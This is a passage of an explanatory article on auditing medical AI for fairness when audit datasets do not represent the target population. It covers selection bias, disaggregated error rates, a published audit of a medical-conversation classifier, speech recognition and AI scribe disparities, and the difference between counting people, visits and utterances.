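# Auditing Medical AI for Fairness When the Dataset Does Not Match the Population

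## What a fairness audit measures and what it assumes about its data

A fairness audit of a medical AI system measures whether the system works as well for one group as for another. The system might be a program that looks for disease in X-rays, a score that alerts nurses to sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), or software that analyzes transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The groups are usually sexes, ethnic groups, age bands or speakers of different first languages. Auditors run the system on cases for which they already have the correct answers, score it separately for each group and compare the scores. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation, and *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes it as common practice in healthcare.

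Some of the demand for fairness audits comes from regulators. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the EU's AI Act never defines bias or fairness. But the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to document how well a system performs for the particular groups it will serve. That requirement concerns future patients, while auditors only have data on past patients, usually only those whose records someone happened to keep.

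### From a table of counts to a gap

A 2020 audit looked at models that process recorded doctor–patient conversations. Suppose a different model reads visit transcripts and flags patients who may have depression. The auditors test it on 1,000 patients from one group, all of whom a psychiatrist has interviewed. The figures are made up.

| | Has depression | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 150 | 80 | 230 |
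| Model does not flag | 50 | 720 | 770 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the model flags: 150/200, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags: 80/800, or 10%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really are cases: 150/230, or about 65%.
- The false omission rate is the share of unflagged patients who were cases after all, so that the model missed them: 50/770, or about 6.5%.

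The true and false positive rates divide by a column total, the number of patients who do or do not have the condition. The other two divide by a row total, the number of patients the model did or did not flag, so they also depend on prevalence, the share of the group that truly has the condition (20% here). A depressed patient has most reason to care about the true positive rate, while a doctor looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value.

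The auditors then fill in the same table for a second group and subtract. If the model flags only 60% of that group's real cases, the gap in true positive rates is 15 percentage points. In symbols, with Ŷ = 1 for "flagged", Y = 1 for "has depression" and A for the group, the gap is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

The requirement that this gap be zero is called equal opportunity. The same requirement is called predictive equality when applied to false positive rates and predictive parity when applied to positive predictive values.

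### The assumption about the data

All of these numbers describe the patients in the table, but the auditors want to draw a conclusion about a target population, which is all the people or visits the audit is about. For a depression model on sale to clinics across a country, that might be every adult in the country, including those who see a doctor once in five years. The dataset is the cases the auditors have. Selection is everything that determines whether a member of the target population is in the dataset, such as who can get to a clinic, who has insurance, which clinics record conversations and who agrees to the recording. Statisticians write S = 1 for those who are in the dataset and S = 0 for those who are not.

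In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) use an example where the target is the US population and the data come from a single hospital. The variable S marks whether a person attended that hospital, which depends partly on income, education and disability status. This is a convenience dataset, which people use because it is available, although it was not drawn as a sample from the target population. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) describes such opportunistic collection, for instance from a few hospitals in scattered cities, as common.

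To carry a gap over from the dataset to the target population, the auditors ordinarily assume that

P(X, Y, A | S = 1) = P(X, Y, A),

where X is the model's input (here, the transcript), Y the outcome and A the group. The left side is how often each combination of the three occurs in the dataset, and the right side is how often it occurs in the target population. In words, the dataset is a miniature of the population, with every kind of patient present in the right proportion apart from chance.

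Auditors often leave this assumption unstated. De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, observe that people tend to take a fairness figure computed from observed data as accurate. The dataset alone cannot confirm the equation, because it does not include the people with S = 0. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that, under selection, an evaluation by group may be invalid unless the auditors make explicit assumptions about how the selection worked. Outside information helps a little, since censuses and registries cover age, sex or income, but Liu and colleagues note that a representative set of full medical records can cost too much to collect and may run into privacy rules.

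A mismatch between dataset and population also affected the general performance of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning score. Its developers trained it on data from three healthcare systems. It went into use across the United States, and critics later found that it generalised poorly.

### Why a bigger dataset may not help

Sampling error is the difference between a rate in the dataset and the rate in the population that arises by chance. For a proportion p and n cases drawn at random, its typical size (the standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n), so four times the data halves it. Selection bias is a systematic error that arises because some kinds of people are less likely than others to get into the dataset. Collecting more cases in the same way does not correct this, because those people remain just as unlikely to be included.

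Vaccination surveys from 2021 show the difference clearly because, unusually, there was an official count to check them against. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared several surveys with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency. One survey, which recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week, put first-dose uptake in May at 70% of adults, against the CDC's 53%, according to a Harvard news account (2021). A random sample of that size would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 points. The survey was 17 points off, roughly the standard error of a random sample of nine people. A panel of about 1,000, which recruited by postal address and lent tablets to members without internet access, was about 4 points off.

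Bradley and colleagues account for such errors with an exact formula:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents, and σ is the standard deviation of whatever the survey measures. ρ is the correlation between being in the dataset and the thing measured. With about 255 million US adults and 250,000 respondents, the square root is about 32, and σ for a yes-or-no question near 50% is about 0.5. A correlation of roughly 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice, is then enough to produce all 17 points. The formula holds for any average, including a true positive rate. In that case, N is the number of a group's real cases in the target population, n is the number of those cases in the dataset, and the thing measured is whether the model flags them.

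*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, between May and September 2021, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated vaccine uptake by 37 percentage points on average, while a survey with 2,700 respondents overestimated it by 14 points.

Even when two groups went through the same selection, the error cancels out of the gap between them only if selection shifts both rates by the same amount, and there is no general reason to expect that. When Bradley and colleagues ranked the US states by vaccine uptake in March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking agreed only weakly with the CDC's, with a rank correlation of 0.31 (1 would be perfect agreement). By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, even though the survey's overall error had grown. Comparisons can therefore sometimes be accurate when the overall level is biased,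 but an auditor can't tell when from the survey alone.

### Three faults that look alike

When people call a dataset unrepresentative of some group, they may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ. Splitting the left side of the assumption into two factors helps to keep them apart:

P(X, Y, A | S = 1) = P(A | S = 1) × P(X, Y | A, S = 1).

P(A | S = 1) is each group's share of the dataset, and P(X, Y | A, S = 1) is the joint distribution of X and Y within each group in the dataset.

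A group may make up a smaller share of the dataset than of the population. If its members in the dataset are a random sample of the whole group, the group's measured rates are right on average but noisy, and more data from the same source fixes this. With 20 patients who have the condition and a true positive rate of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. With 2,000 such patients, it is about 2 points.

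When a group is scarce in the *training* data, the model itself can become worse for that group. In *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) distinguish a training set that is small but keeps the groups in proportion from one in which some groups have too small a share. In their experiments on benchmark datasets, collecting more training cases from the scarce group typically widened the measured discrimination when the new cases came from the same biased source. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* likewise reports that over-sampling an under-represented group can leave a classifier more biased against it. Checking how well each group is represented in the training data therefore cannot replace an audit.

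A group can also have the right share of the dataset and still yield the wrong rates, because its members in the dataset differ from those outside it. A dataset drawn mostly from urban hospitals may contain plenty of older women but few who live two hours from a clinic. Adding more records from the same hospitals would only narrow the margin of error around the same wrong figure. Matching the population on the usual demographic variables is not enough either. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, another survey that Bradley and colleagues examined, weighted its responses by race and education and still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten percentage points in late May 2021.

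A variable's recorded values can also mean different things for different groups, even when the dataset matches the population. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) call an audit valid when it evaluates the quantity that the auditors want to assess. Their main example comes from the courts, where models meant to predict reoffending are trained on records of re-arrest. Arrest rates differ by race even for crimes whose prevalence differs little by race, so a model that seems accurate when tested against arrests may predict crime quite inaccurately.

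Outcome labels in medical data can also be biased. Men on average report less pain than women in healthcare settings, according to Barr and colleagues. If the outcome label is severe pain as the patient reports it, some men in severe pain will be recorded as non-cases, and the audit will count a model's correct flags for them as false positives. Even if the dataset included the entire target population, so that the assumption about selection held exactly for the recorded variables, the audit would still be wrong.

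### Wrong verdicts in both directions

Selection can hide a gap between groups' true positive rates or create one. Suppose the depression model flags 80% of depressed patients who see a doctor often but only 50% of those who rarely do, perhaps because rare visitors spend the whole visit on another complaint. Each group's true positive rate then depends on its mix of frequent and rare visitors. The table covers only depressed patients, and its test of fairness is equal true positive rates.

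| | Group | Frequent visitors, target population | True positive rate, target population | Frequent visitors, dataset | True positive rate, dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair model passes | A | 90% | 77% | 90% | 77% |
| | B | 40% | 62% | 90% | 77% |
| Fair model fails | A | 60% | 68% | 90% | 77% |
| | B | 60% | 68% | 30% | 59% |

In the upper example, the dataset includes very few of the group B patients who rarely visit, so the audit misses a real 15-point gap. In the lower example, the model does equally well for both groups, but the audit shows a false 18-point gap because the dataset combines group A's patients from a family practice with group B's patients from a walk-in clinic. Neither result depends on how many patients the auditors have.

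The size of such errors in practice is harder to establish. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues generated artificial datasets with known right answers, skewed the labelled part to varying degrees and computed the gaps in the ordinary way. In the most skewed datasets, the average error reached 25 to 40 percentage points. Some of these datasets had two groups of equal size, so their errors can't be explained by one group having less data.

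These were deliberately hard cases, though, and the researchers present the wrong verdict as a risk but don't document it happening in a real deployment. They also applied their correction method to MutPred2, a tool that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease, and found gaps of at most about 2 points between ancestry groups. They had no uncorrected figures to compare these with, because the labelled data didn't include patients' ancestry.

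## An example: auditing models that process doctor–patient conversations

Two researchers at Abridge, a company that makes software for recording and summarizing medical visits, conducted the 2020 audit mentioned earlier. *Towards Fairness in Classifying Medical Conversations into SOAP Sections* (Ferracane and Konam, 2021) describes their audit of a model that was already in use. The model sorts each utterance (a short stretch of one person's speech) in a transcript into a section of a SOAP note, a standard format for writing up a visit. The sections are Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (what the doctor measures or observes), Assessment (the diagnosis), and Plan (the treatment and follow-up). Everything else, such as small talk, goes into a fifth class, None.

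Patients stand to benefit most from the Plan section. If the software highlights utterances that belong in that section, a patient is more likely to fill a new prescription or book the next appointment. Ferracane and Konam asked whether some groups got less of this benefit than others.

### Ninety comparisons

The researchers had 63,000 hand-transcribed conversations. They used 52,000 for training and 5,000 others, containing about 1.15 million utterances, for the audit. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, and it performed poorly for everyone. Its F1 score, which combines the true positive rate and the positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 100, was 37.6 overall and 24.5 for Plan.

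Medical practices supplied the patients' details. From these the researchers formed 18 disadvantaged groups, using race or ethnicity, gender, socio-economic status, age, obesity, mental health and location. Some of the definitions are crude: a patient who weighed 250 pounds or more counted as obese, and anyone seeing a psychiatrist counted as having a mental health problem. Each group had an advantaged counterpart, such as privately insured patients for the uninsured. With five classes, that makes 90 comparisons, and the researchers calculated three measures for each:

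- The average odds difference is the mean of two gaps, one in false positive rates and one in true positive rates. Zero means equality, and anything beyond 0.1 in either direction counts as a disparity. A lower true positive rate and a higher false positive rate can cancel out.
- The equal opportunity ratio is the disadvantaged group's true positive rate divided by the advantaged group's. A value below 0.8 favours the advantaged group and a value above 1.25 the disadvantaged one.
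- The false omission rate ratio has the same limits, but with the advantaged group's rate on top, because a high false omission rate is bad for patients.

The limits come from US guidelines on employment discrimination. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the researchers used a permutation test. They pooled the data for two groups, split it at random into two new groups and recalculated the measure, repeating the split 1,000 times. They called a difference significant if fewer than about 1% of the random splits produced one as large.

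Only seven of the 90 comparisons favoured the advantaged group significantly and by more than the limits allow. Each crossed the limit on just one measure, the false omission rate ratio in five cases and the equal opportunity ratio in two. With 270 tests at the 1% level, two or three would be significant by chance even if no groups differed, although they would also have to cross a limit to count.

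The full results contain other large differences. Ferracane and Konam followed up only those that favoured the advantaged group, so they did not pursue the false omission rate ratio of 4.15 for Objective, which favoured psychiatrists' patients. In one comparison, of Objective utterances in incarcerated patients' conversations, all three measures crossed their limits to the disadvantage of the same group. The researchers set it aside because it included only 75 utterances.

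### Leaving out specialties

For Asian patients, the false omission rate ratio for Plan was 0.69, meaning that an utterance the model left out of Plan was about 1.45 times as likely to belong there as one it left out in a White patient's conversation. The two groups' rates probably differ by about one percentage point at most, because only 3.3% of all utterances belong to Plan and a model that does better than guessing has a false omission rate below that share. The model also found Plan utterances almost equally often in both groups, with an equal opportunity ratio of 0.97. The false omission rate depends on prevalence, here the share of utterances that belong to Plan, so it can differ between groups that the model serves equally well.

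The researchers then looked for causes by searching for words that strongly signal a class but are less prominent in the disadvantaged group's conversations. For instance, "blood" and "blood work" signal Plan and were less prominent in Asian patients' conversations, which suggested that these patients had a different mix of appointments. So the researchers left out specialties that the disadvantaged group visited more often and recalculated the ratio.

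| Class | Groups | False omission rate ratio | Specialties left out | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Asian and White | 0.69 | Cardiology, ophthalmology | 0.83 |
| Plan | Hispanic women and White men | 0.71 | Allergy | 0.82 |
| Plan | Incarcerated and living at home | 0.71 | Infectious disease | 0.82 |
| Objective | Adults over 64 and younger adults | 0.69 | Ophthalmology | 0.75 |
| Objective | Uninsured and privately insured | 0.67 | Infectious disease | 1.71 |

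All three Plan ratios came back within the limits, but only just. The differences in the mix of visits were modest. Cardiology accounted for 5.3% of Plan utterances in the Asian group and 3.6% in the White group, and ophthalmology for 1.0% and 0.2%. The model performed worse on both specialties regardless of the patient's race, so visit type is a plausible explanation for the Asian group's result. It is a less convincing explanation for the Hispanic and incarcerated groups. The model performed worse on allergy visits only when the patient was Hispanic, so the specialty alone can't be the cause. When the researchers compared incarcerated patients with people living at home, the model performed no worse on infectious disease visits in general.

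The ratio for older adults stayed outside the limits, at 0.75. For uninsured patients it rose from 0.67 to 1.71, well above the upper limit of 1.25, so the gap reversed and grew, although the paper describes the disparity as erased. Uninsured patients made up only about 1% of the dataset, and infectious disease visits were 6.3% of their data, so a few conversations could have caused the change, and neither ratio is a sound basis for saying whom the model favours.

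Even if visit type convincingly explained a gap, the gap would not necessarily be acceptable, because Asian patients who see a cardiologist still have to rely on the model's output.

The two remaining results concern the None class, where the equal opportunity ratio was 0.78 for Black patients and 0.76 for Black women. Ferracane and Konam saw no clear harm in misclassified small talk and did not pursue these results. However, when the model misclassifies an utterance that belongs in None, it puts that utterance in one of the four sections of the note. Black patients' notes would then contain more irrelevant material, which seems worth checking.

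### What rests on the population assumption

Ferracane and Konam call the assumption about the data "naïve" and say that it probably doesn't hold. They reason that a study of medical conversations disfavours groups with fewer visits, for instance because people distrust doctors or risk losing their jobs if they take time off. They began with the model because it was the part they could control.

Some of their findings don't depend on the assumption. In these 5,000 conversations, the false omission rate for Plan was higher for Asian patients than for White patients, and cardiology and ophthalmology visits were harder to classify. A developer could act on these results without knowing anything about the rest of the country. The audit is also a reasonable guide to how the model would perform on more conversations from the same practices, with the same kinds of patients.

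The other 83 comparisons showed no significant disadvantage beyond the limits. This is reassuring, but it may not apply to patients in general, because the comparisons provide little evidence about people who see a doctor once in five years. If the model does worse on their conversations, the audit could have missed a gap or shown a false one, as in the depression example.

The explanation by visit type also rests partly on the assumption. How often Asian patients in the dataset see a cardiologist depends both on who needs one and on which practices recorded their visits. With different practices, the ratio for Asian patients might have been within the limits from the start, and another group's ratio might have been outside them. People who have no visits get no highlighted Plan at all, and comparing error rates among recorded patients doesn't measure that loss.

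### Speech recognition

Because people had transcribed the conversations, the audit skipped a step that now produces many of the errors. Current products usually begin with automatic speech recognition. Its standard measure is the word error rate,

(S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words that the system substitutes, deletes and inserts, and N is the number of words in a correct transcript.

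*ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash et al., 2025) tested eight speech recognition systems on 162 recordings of real clinical interviews in Hindi, Kannada (a language of southern India) and Indian English. The speakers were 110 patients and 7 clinicians at one teaching hospital for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Many of the hospital's patients are poor and receive free treatment, so the sample includes people who are scarce in most datasets of this kind. It still represents India narrowly, since 83% of the recordings are of patients from the south.

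The most accurate system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a word error rate of 14% in English, 19% in Hindi and 35% in Kannada. OpenAI's Whisper had error rates of 47%, 72% and 99%. Newer models may well do better, but nearly all the systems did best in English and worst in Kannada.

The researchers compared error rates between groups of speakers for only one system, made by the Indian company Sarvam. Its median word error rate was 57% for patients and 50% for clinicians. It was also higher for patients without a degree (43%) than for graduates (38%), but much of that difference may come from language, because about two-thirds of the English interviews were with graduates, compared with less than a quarter of those in Hindi or Kannada. Within English, the rates were nearly equal (32% for patients without a degree and 33% for graduates), while in Kannada the gap was about 5 points.

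Some of the audit's other comparisons are too unreliable to use. The error rate for women overall, 47%, is lower than the rates for female patients (63%) and female doctors (48%), which could not happen if the researchers had calculated all three the same way. Patients from western India had a word error rate of 61% in English, which the paper attributes to their frequent use of abbreviations, but that figure comes from a single recording.

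The difference between patients and clinicians does appear in another study. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, used Google's NotebookLM to transcribe 12 practice visits in which medical students examined actors. NotebookLM omitted or got wrong 7.2% of the patients' words, but only 1.9% of the students'. Only three men played the patients, all with the same case, and their individual error rates ranged from 4.2% to 8.7%. The actor with the lowest rate also had the fewest instances of overlapping speech. Because every patient was male, the researchers could compare the sexes only among the students, where the rates were 1.6% for women and 2.2% for men.

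An earlier study of race has a similar weakness. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested four speech recognition systems on the speech of patients receiving nursing care at home in New York. With one of Amazon's systems, the median word error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients, according to the scoping review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. The abstract mentions 35 patients and 860 utterances, but all the utterances came from ten of those patients, five Black and five White.

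The researchers had chosen the longest recordings with engaged patients and little background noise. Patients also had to speak English well and be able to consent without help. These criteria probably lowered the error rates for both groups, but we can't tell from ten clear recordings whether the selection narrowed or widened the gap. With five speakers in each group, one or two unusual voices could account for much of the 17-point difference.

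### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a visit, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note, so its mistakes can come from the transcript or the summary. Some could be dangerous. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, points to higher error rates for accented speech in medical dictation, where errors can include wrong drug names and doses.

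Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes on telephone calls. The consultations comprised 57 recordings of UK doctors with actors, 45 US encounters from an existing benchmark and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. None involved a real patient at the time of testing.

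The failure rate depended heavily on which consultations were used. It was 43.4% for the UK recordings and 13.5% for one set of the written scenarios. It also depended on how strictly the AI reviewers judged each suspected error. In a sample of 1,295 suspected errors, they confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Anyone comparing groups of patients would therefore need to keep the type of consultation and the reviewing standard the same across groups, because a difference in either could produce a gap that has nothing to do with the patients.

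The evidence on accents is mixed. In *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026) tested a scribe on simulated primary-care visits and found no significant difference in errors across seven accents. They used the same transcripts for every accent, which isolated pronunciation well but left out the hesitations, unusual word choices and switches of language that often come with speaking a second language. In a separate test on public recordings of people with speech impairments, accuracy was nearly perfect for speakers with a cleft palate but fell sharply for those with phonological impairment, a difficulty with the sound patterns of speech.

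*Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), by contrast, reports that speech systems performed more than 10% worse on African-accented English than on native accents. Its data are 50 simulated conversations, some medical and some not. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a summary can be correct even when some words in the transcript are wrong.

More than 26 million people in the United States prefer a language other than English. Yet *Beyond Time Saved*, a 2026 framework for evaluating AI documentation, notes that most published evaluations of AI scribes have looked at English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. One exception is *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, which used simulated visits in English and Spanish. When an interpreter made a mistake, the scribes could carry it into the note, and how they did so varied with who was speaking and the type of mistake.

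Studies of real visits also have gaps. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) covers 535 consultations with 12 Dutch family doctors, about half from a period when the doctors had a scribe. The doctors said the scribe's summaries tended to be worse when patients switched between languages, when several people took part, and on phone calls. These are impressions, and the study did not set out to measure error rates by patient group. It would also have had few poor patients to compare, because in the typical practice only 2% of patients came from a deprived area.

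As AI scribes spread, their recordings may become the easiest source of data for the next audit. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a Stanford study of 10,344 emergency visits, found that doctors used a scribe in only 18.2% of them. The patients in those visits had a median age of 38, compared with 41 for the rest, so an audit of the recordings alone would have a sample younger than the department's patients as a whole.

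## Choosing whom the audit is about: people, visits or utterances

Auditors have to decide what the target population consists of before they calculate rates. Suppose a chain of clinics wants to audit software that drafts notes from recorded visits. The target population could be all adults who live near the clinics, all patients who come in during the next year, or all of next year's visits. Someone who comes in twelve times counts once in a population of people and twelve times in a population of visits. Ferracane and Konam scored every utterance separately, and the conversations in their audit averaged about 230 utterances. If the clinics' auditors did the same with conversations of that length, that patient could count almost 3,000 times.

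The sampling unit is what the audit counts once, such as a person, a visit or an utterance. Auditors can easily adopt a unit without choosing it, because a dataset of recordings usually has one row per visit or utterance, and an ordinary average weights every row equally. They also need to specify which place, period and kinds of visit the population covers. For example, someone who sees a doctor every other year belongs to the population of patients seen within two years, but may be absent from the population seen within one.

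### Why frequent visitors count for more

Let N_g be the number of people in group g and v_g their mean number of visits a year. The group makes N_g v_g visits, so its share of all visits is

N_g v_g / Σ N v,

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the groups. Dividing this by the group's share of the population leaves v_g / v̄, where v̄ is the mean number of visits in the whole population. A group that visits half as often as average therefore has half the share of visits that it has of people, however carefully the auditors sample the visits.

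The same thing happens within each group, where it changes the error rate itself. Let V be the number of visits a person makes in a year and m the share of those visits on which the model makes a mistake. If each person counts once, the group's error rate is E[m], the average of m over its members. If each visit counts once, the error rate is total mistakes divided by total visits, or E[Vm]/E[V], because each person contributes V visits and Vm mistakes.

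The covariance of V and m, which is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, equals E[Vm] − E[V]E[m]. Rearranging gives

E[Vm] / E[V] = E[m] + Cov(V, m) / E[V].

The two rates agree only when the covariance is zero. If the model does better on people who visit often, the covariance is negative and the visit-level rate falls below the person-level rate. This difference occurs even in a random sample of visits. Weighting can recover the person-level rate from such a sample, but only for people who visited at least once, since the others have no m to average.

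### The same model, two different gaps

Suppose low users make one visit a year, and the model makes mistakes on 20% of their visits. High users make five visits a year, and the model makes mistakes on 8% of them. These error rates are the same in both groups, but the groups contain different proportions of low and high users.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low users (1 visit, 20% errors) | 25% | 75% |
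| High users (5 visits, 8% errors) | 75% | 25% |
| Mean visits per person | 4 | 2 |
| Person-level error rate | 11% | 17% |
| Visit-level error rate | 8.75% | 12.5% |

In group B, the person-level rate is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 8% = 17%. Among 100 members of the group, the 75 low users make 75 visits, 15 of them with mistakes, and the 25 high users make 125 visits, 10 of them with mistakes. The visit-level rate is therefore 25 mistakes in 200 visits, or 12.5%. In group A, 100 people make 400 visits with 35 mistakes, a visit-level rate of 8.75%.

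Counting visits shrinks the gap between the groups from 6 percentage points to 3.75. The covariance is −0.09 in both groups, but the formula divides it by the mean number of visits, which is 4 in group A and 2 in group B. The rate therefore falls by 2.25 points in group A and by 4.5 points in group B, so the model's figures improve more for group B, whose members see doctors less often.

Group B is also scarcer among the visits. If it makes up 20% of the population, its share of visits is

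(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4) = 0.4 / 3.6,

or 11%. Out of 1,000 recorded visits, about 111 would come from group B and only 42 from its low users, although those low users are 15% of the population.

The gap could instead widen with other numbers. If frequent visitors have complicated illnesses that the model handles badly, the covariance is positive and the visit-level rates are higher than the person-level ones. Ferracane and Konam did not compare error rates by how often patients visited, so their results don't show whether visit-level rates would be higher or lower than person-level ones for a model like theirs.

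### An old problem in health surveys

Shepard and Neutra (1977), in *A pitfall in sampling medical visits*, met the same problem when they estimated how many patients with high blood pressure used a teaching hospital's medical clinic. An unweighted sample of visits gave an estimate of 7,373 patients. When they weighted each visit inversely to the number of visits its patient had made, the estimate fell to 2,250, and the estimated share of these patients still in treatment after 18 months fell from 68% to 51%. The covariance was positive here because people who keep their appointments are more likely both to be in a sample of visits and to be still in treatment.

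The main US survey of visits to doctors' offices, the National Center for Health Statistics' *National Ambulatory Medical Care Survey*, overrepresents patients who visit often. In 2019, each participating doctor supplied records of about 30 visits from one randomly chosen week. A patient who came every week was certain to come during that week, while a patient who came once a year had a 1 in 52 chance. At 44% of visits, the patient had already seen the same doctor at least three times in the previous 12 months. The Center warns users not to estimate how many people have a given diagnosis from the survey, because it samples visits, not people.

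Recruiting patients at the clinic can also produce a skewed sample. *Assessing the representativeness of physician and patient respondents* compared a primary care survey in Ontario with administrative records and found that participating patients tended to be older, sicker and more often female than the comparison groups. It gives sampling by visit as a possible reason.

### Counting utterances

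When every utterance counts once, a person's weight is their number of visits, V, multiplied by their number of utterances per visit, L. If m now stands for the share of a person's utterances that the model gets wrong, the group's error rate becomes E[VLm]/E[VL]. This gives more weight to people who have more frequent or longer conversations.

In the example, suppose the error rates of 20% and 8% apply to utterances, and high users' visits are twice as long as low users'. Group A's error rate is then 8.4% and group B's is 10.8%, so the gap drops to 2.4 points. Group B's share of the data drops from 11% to 9.5%. If low users had the longer visits instead, perhaps because they save up their complaints, counting utterances would partly correct the overrepresentation of frequent visitors.

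Visit length differs between groups. *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing* (2023) analysed 8.1 million US primary care visits. Black, Hispanic, younger and publicly insured patients had shorter visits, even after the researchers adjusted for scheduled length and visit complexity. Patients without insurance also had shorter visits than those with commercial insurance, according to Medical Economics, although the commercially insured were healthier on average. Several of these groups also make fewer office visits, and they probably say less at each one, so both factors reduce their share of the data when auditors count utterances.

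People spend little time talking with physicians. ACP Internist's *Annual face time between patients and physicians rose since 1979* (2022) puts the yearly total at about 60 minutes per person in 2018, up from 40 minutes in 1979. Nearly all of the increase came from longer visits, since the number of visits per person hardly changed.

Counting utterances can also hide what happens to a particular patient. In Ferracane and Konam's audit, 3,999 of the 5,000 conversations contained utterances that belonged in the Plan section, an average of about 9.5 each. A patient whose plan takes up 40 utterances has ten times as much influence on the true positive rate as one whose plan takes up four. If the software misses all four, the second patient gets no highlighted plan, but the overall rate barely changes. To find such cases, auditors could first score each conversation, for instance by whether the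 software found most of its plan, and then average the scores over conversations or patients.

The 1.15 million utterances also contain less information than 1.15 million independent utterances would. All the utterances in one conversation share the same patient, doctor and topic, so the model's errors on them are likely to be related.

### Who is scarce depends on the setting

The visit-share formula needs real visit rates. The US government publishes them for doctors' offices, for health centres, which often serve areas short of doctors, and for emergency departments. *Visits to Health Centers, by Selected Characteristics* (Santo, Peters and colleagues, 2025, corrected February 2026) gives the health centre rates, and *Emergency Department Visit Rates by Selected Characteristics* (Cairns, Ashman and Kang, 2024) gives the emergency department rates. All rates below are visits per 100 people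 in the group, including people who made no visits.

| | Doctors' offices, 2019 | Health centres, 2023 | Emergency departments, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 321 | 36 | 47 |
| White | 371 | 17 | 45 |
| Black | 294 | 39 | 91 |
| Hispanic | 238 | 77 | 41 |
| Other groups | 192 | 19 | 21 |
| Female | 366 | 45 | 51 |
| Male | 273 | 27 | 44 |

(White, Black and the other groups exclude Hispanic people.)

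Hispanic people made up about 18.5% of the US population in 2019 but 13.8% of office visits. At health centres they made 767.7 visits per 1,000 people, against 363.2 for the whole population, so their share of visits was about twice their share of the population. White people were over-represented in office visits, but their share of health centre visits was less than half their share of the population. Black people's share of emergency visits was nearly twice their share of the population. An auditor with recordings from private practices would have too few Hispanic patients, and one with recordings from health centres would have too few White patients, even though both might describe their target as "American patients".

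The group called "other" was scarce in all three settings. It combines Asian people, American Indians, Pacific Islanders and people of several races, whose visit rates may differ greatly. The survey behind the office and health centre figures leaves out Indian Health Service clinics, so it misses much of the care that some American Indians receive.

Visit rates vary most with age in doctors' offices. Ashman, Santo and Okeyode (2023), in *Characteristics of Office-based Physician Visits by Age, 2019*, report 709 visits per 100 people aged 65 and over, compared with 188 for adults aged 18 to 44 and 153 for children aged 1 to 17. At health centres, the rates did not differ significantly by age. In emergency departments, the rate was between 41 and 47 for every age group from 1 to 74 and rose to 76 for people aged 75 and over.

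A group's overall rate can hide large differences by age. Hispanic children under 15 made 93 office visits per 100 children, compared with 247 for White children. But Hispanic people over 64 had higher estimated rates than White people that age, although those estimates are very imprecise. An auditor who checked only the overall shares might think a dataset had somewhat too few Hispanic patients of all ages, when it mainly lacked Hispanic children.

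These rates are estimates from incomplete samples. Only 398 of 1,758 eligible doctors took part in the office survey, and 95 of 315 sampled health centres took part in theirs. In the office survey, race was missing for 27% of visits, so statisticians filled it in with a model. The difference between Black and White office rates is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance, whereas the difference between Hispanic and White rates is more than three times its standard error.

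The office figures also predate the pandemic. Newer ones by race are hard to find, probably because the office part of the survey now collects data about providers through a questionnaire. For emergency departments, Becker's Hospital Review's *ED visits per 1,000 population, by state* gives a national rate of 422 per 1,000 for 2024, or 42.2 per 100. It draws on a different hospital survey, so the drop from 47 per 100 may not be real.

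### Insurance and people with no visits

Visit rates don't show how visits are spread among people. Auditors need a survey of people to find that out. MACPAC's *Use of Care among Non-Institutionalized Individuals Age 19–64* (2026) draws on such a survey and covers visits to the offices of doctors and other health professionals in 2023. MACPAC is a commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, the public insurance programme mainly for people on low incomes.

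| Adults aged 19–64 | No office visits | 1 | 2–3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.1% | 13.7% | 17.4% | 36.8% |
| Private insurance | 26.0% | 14.2% | 19.4% | 40.4% |
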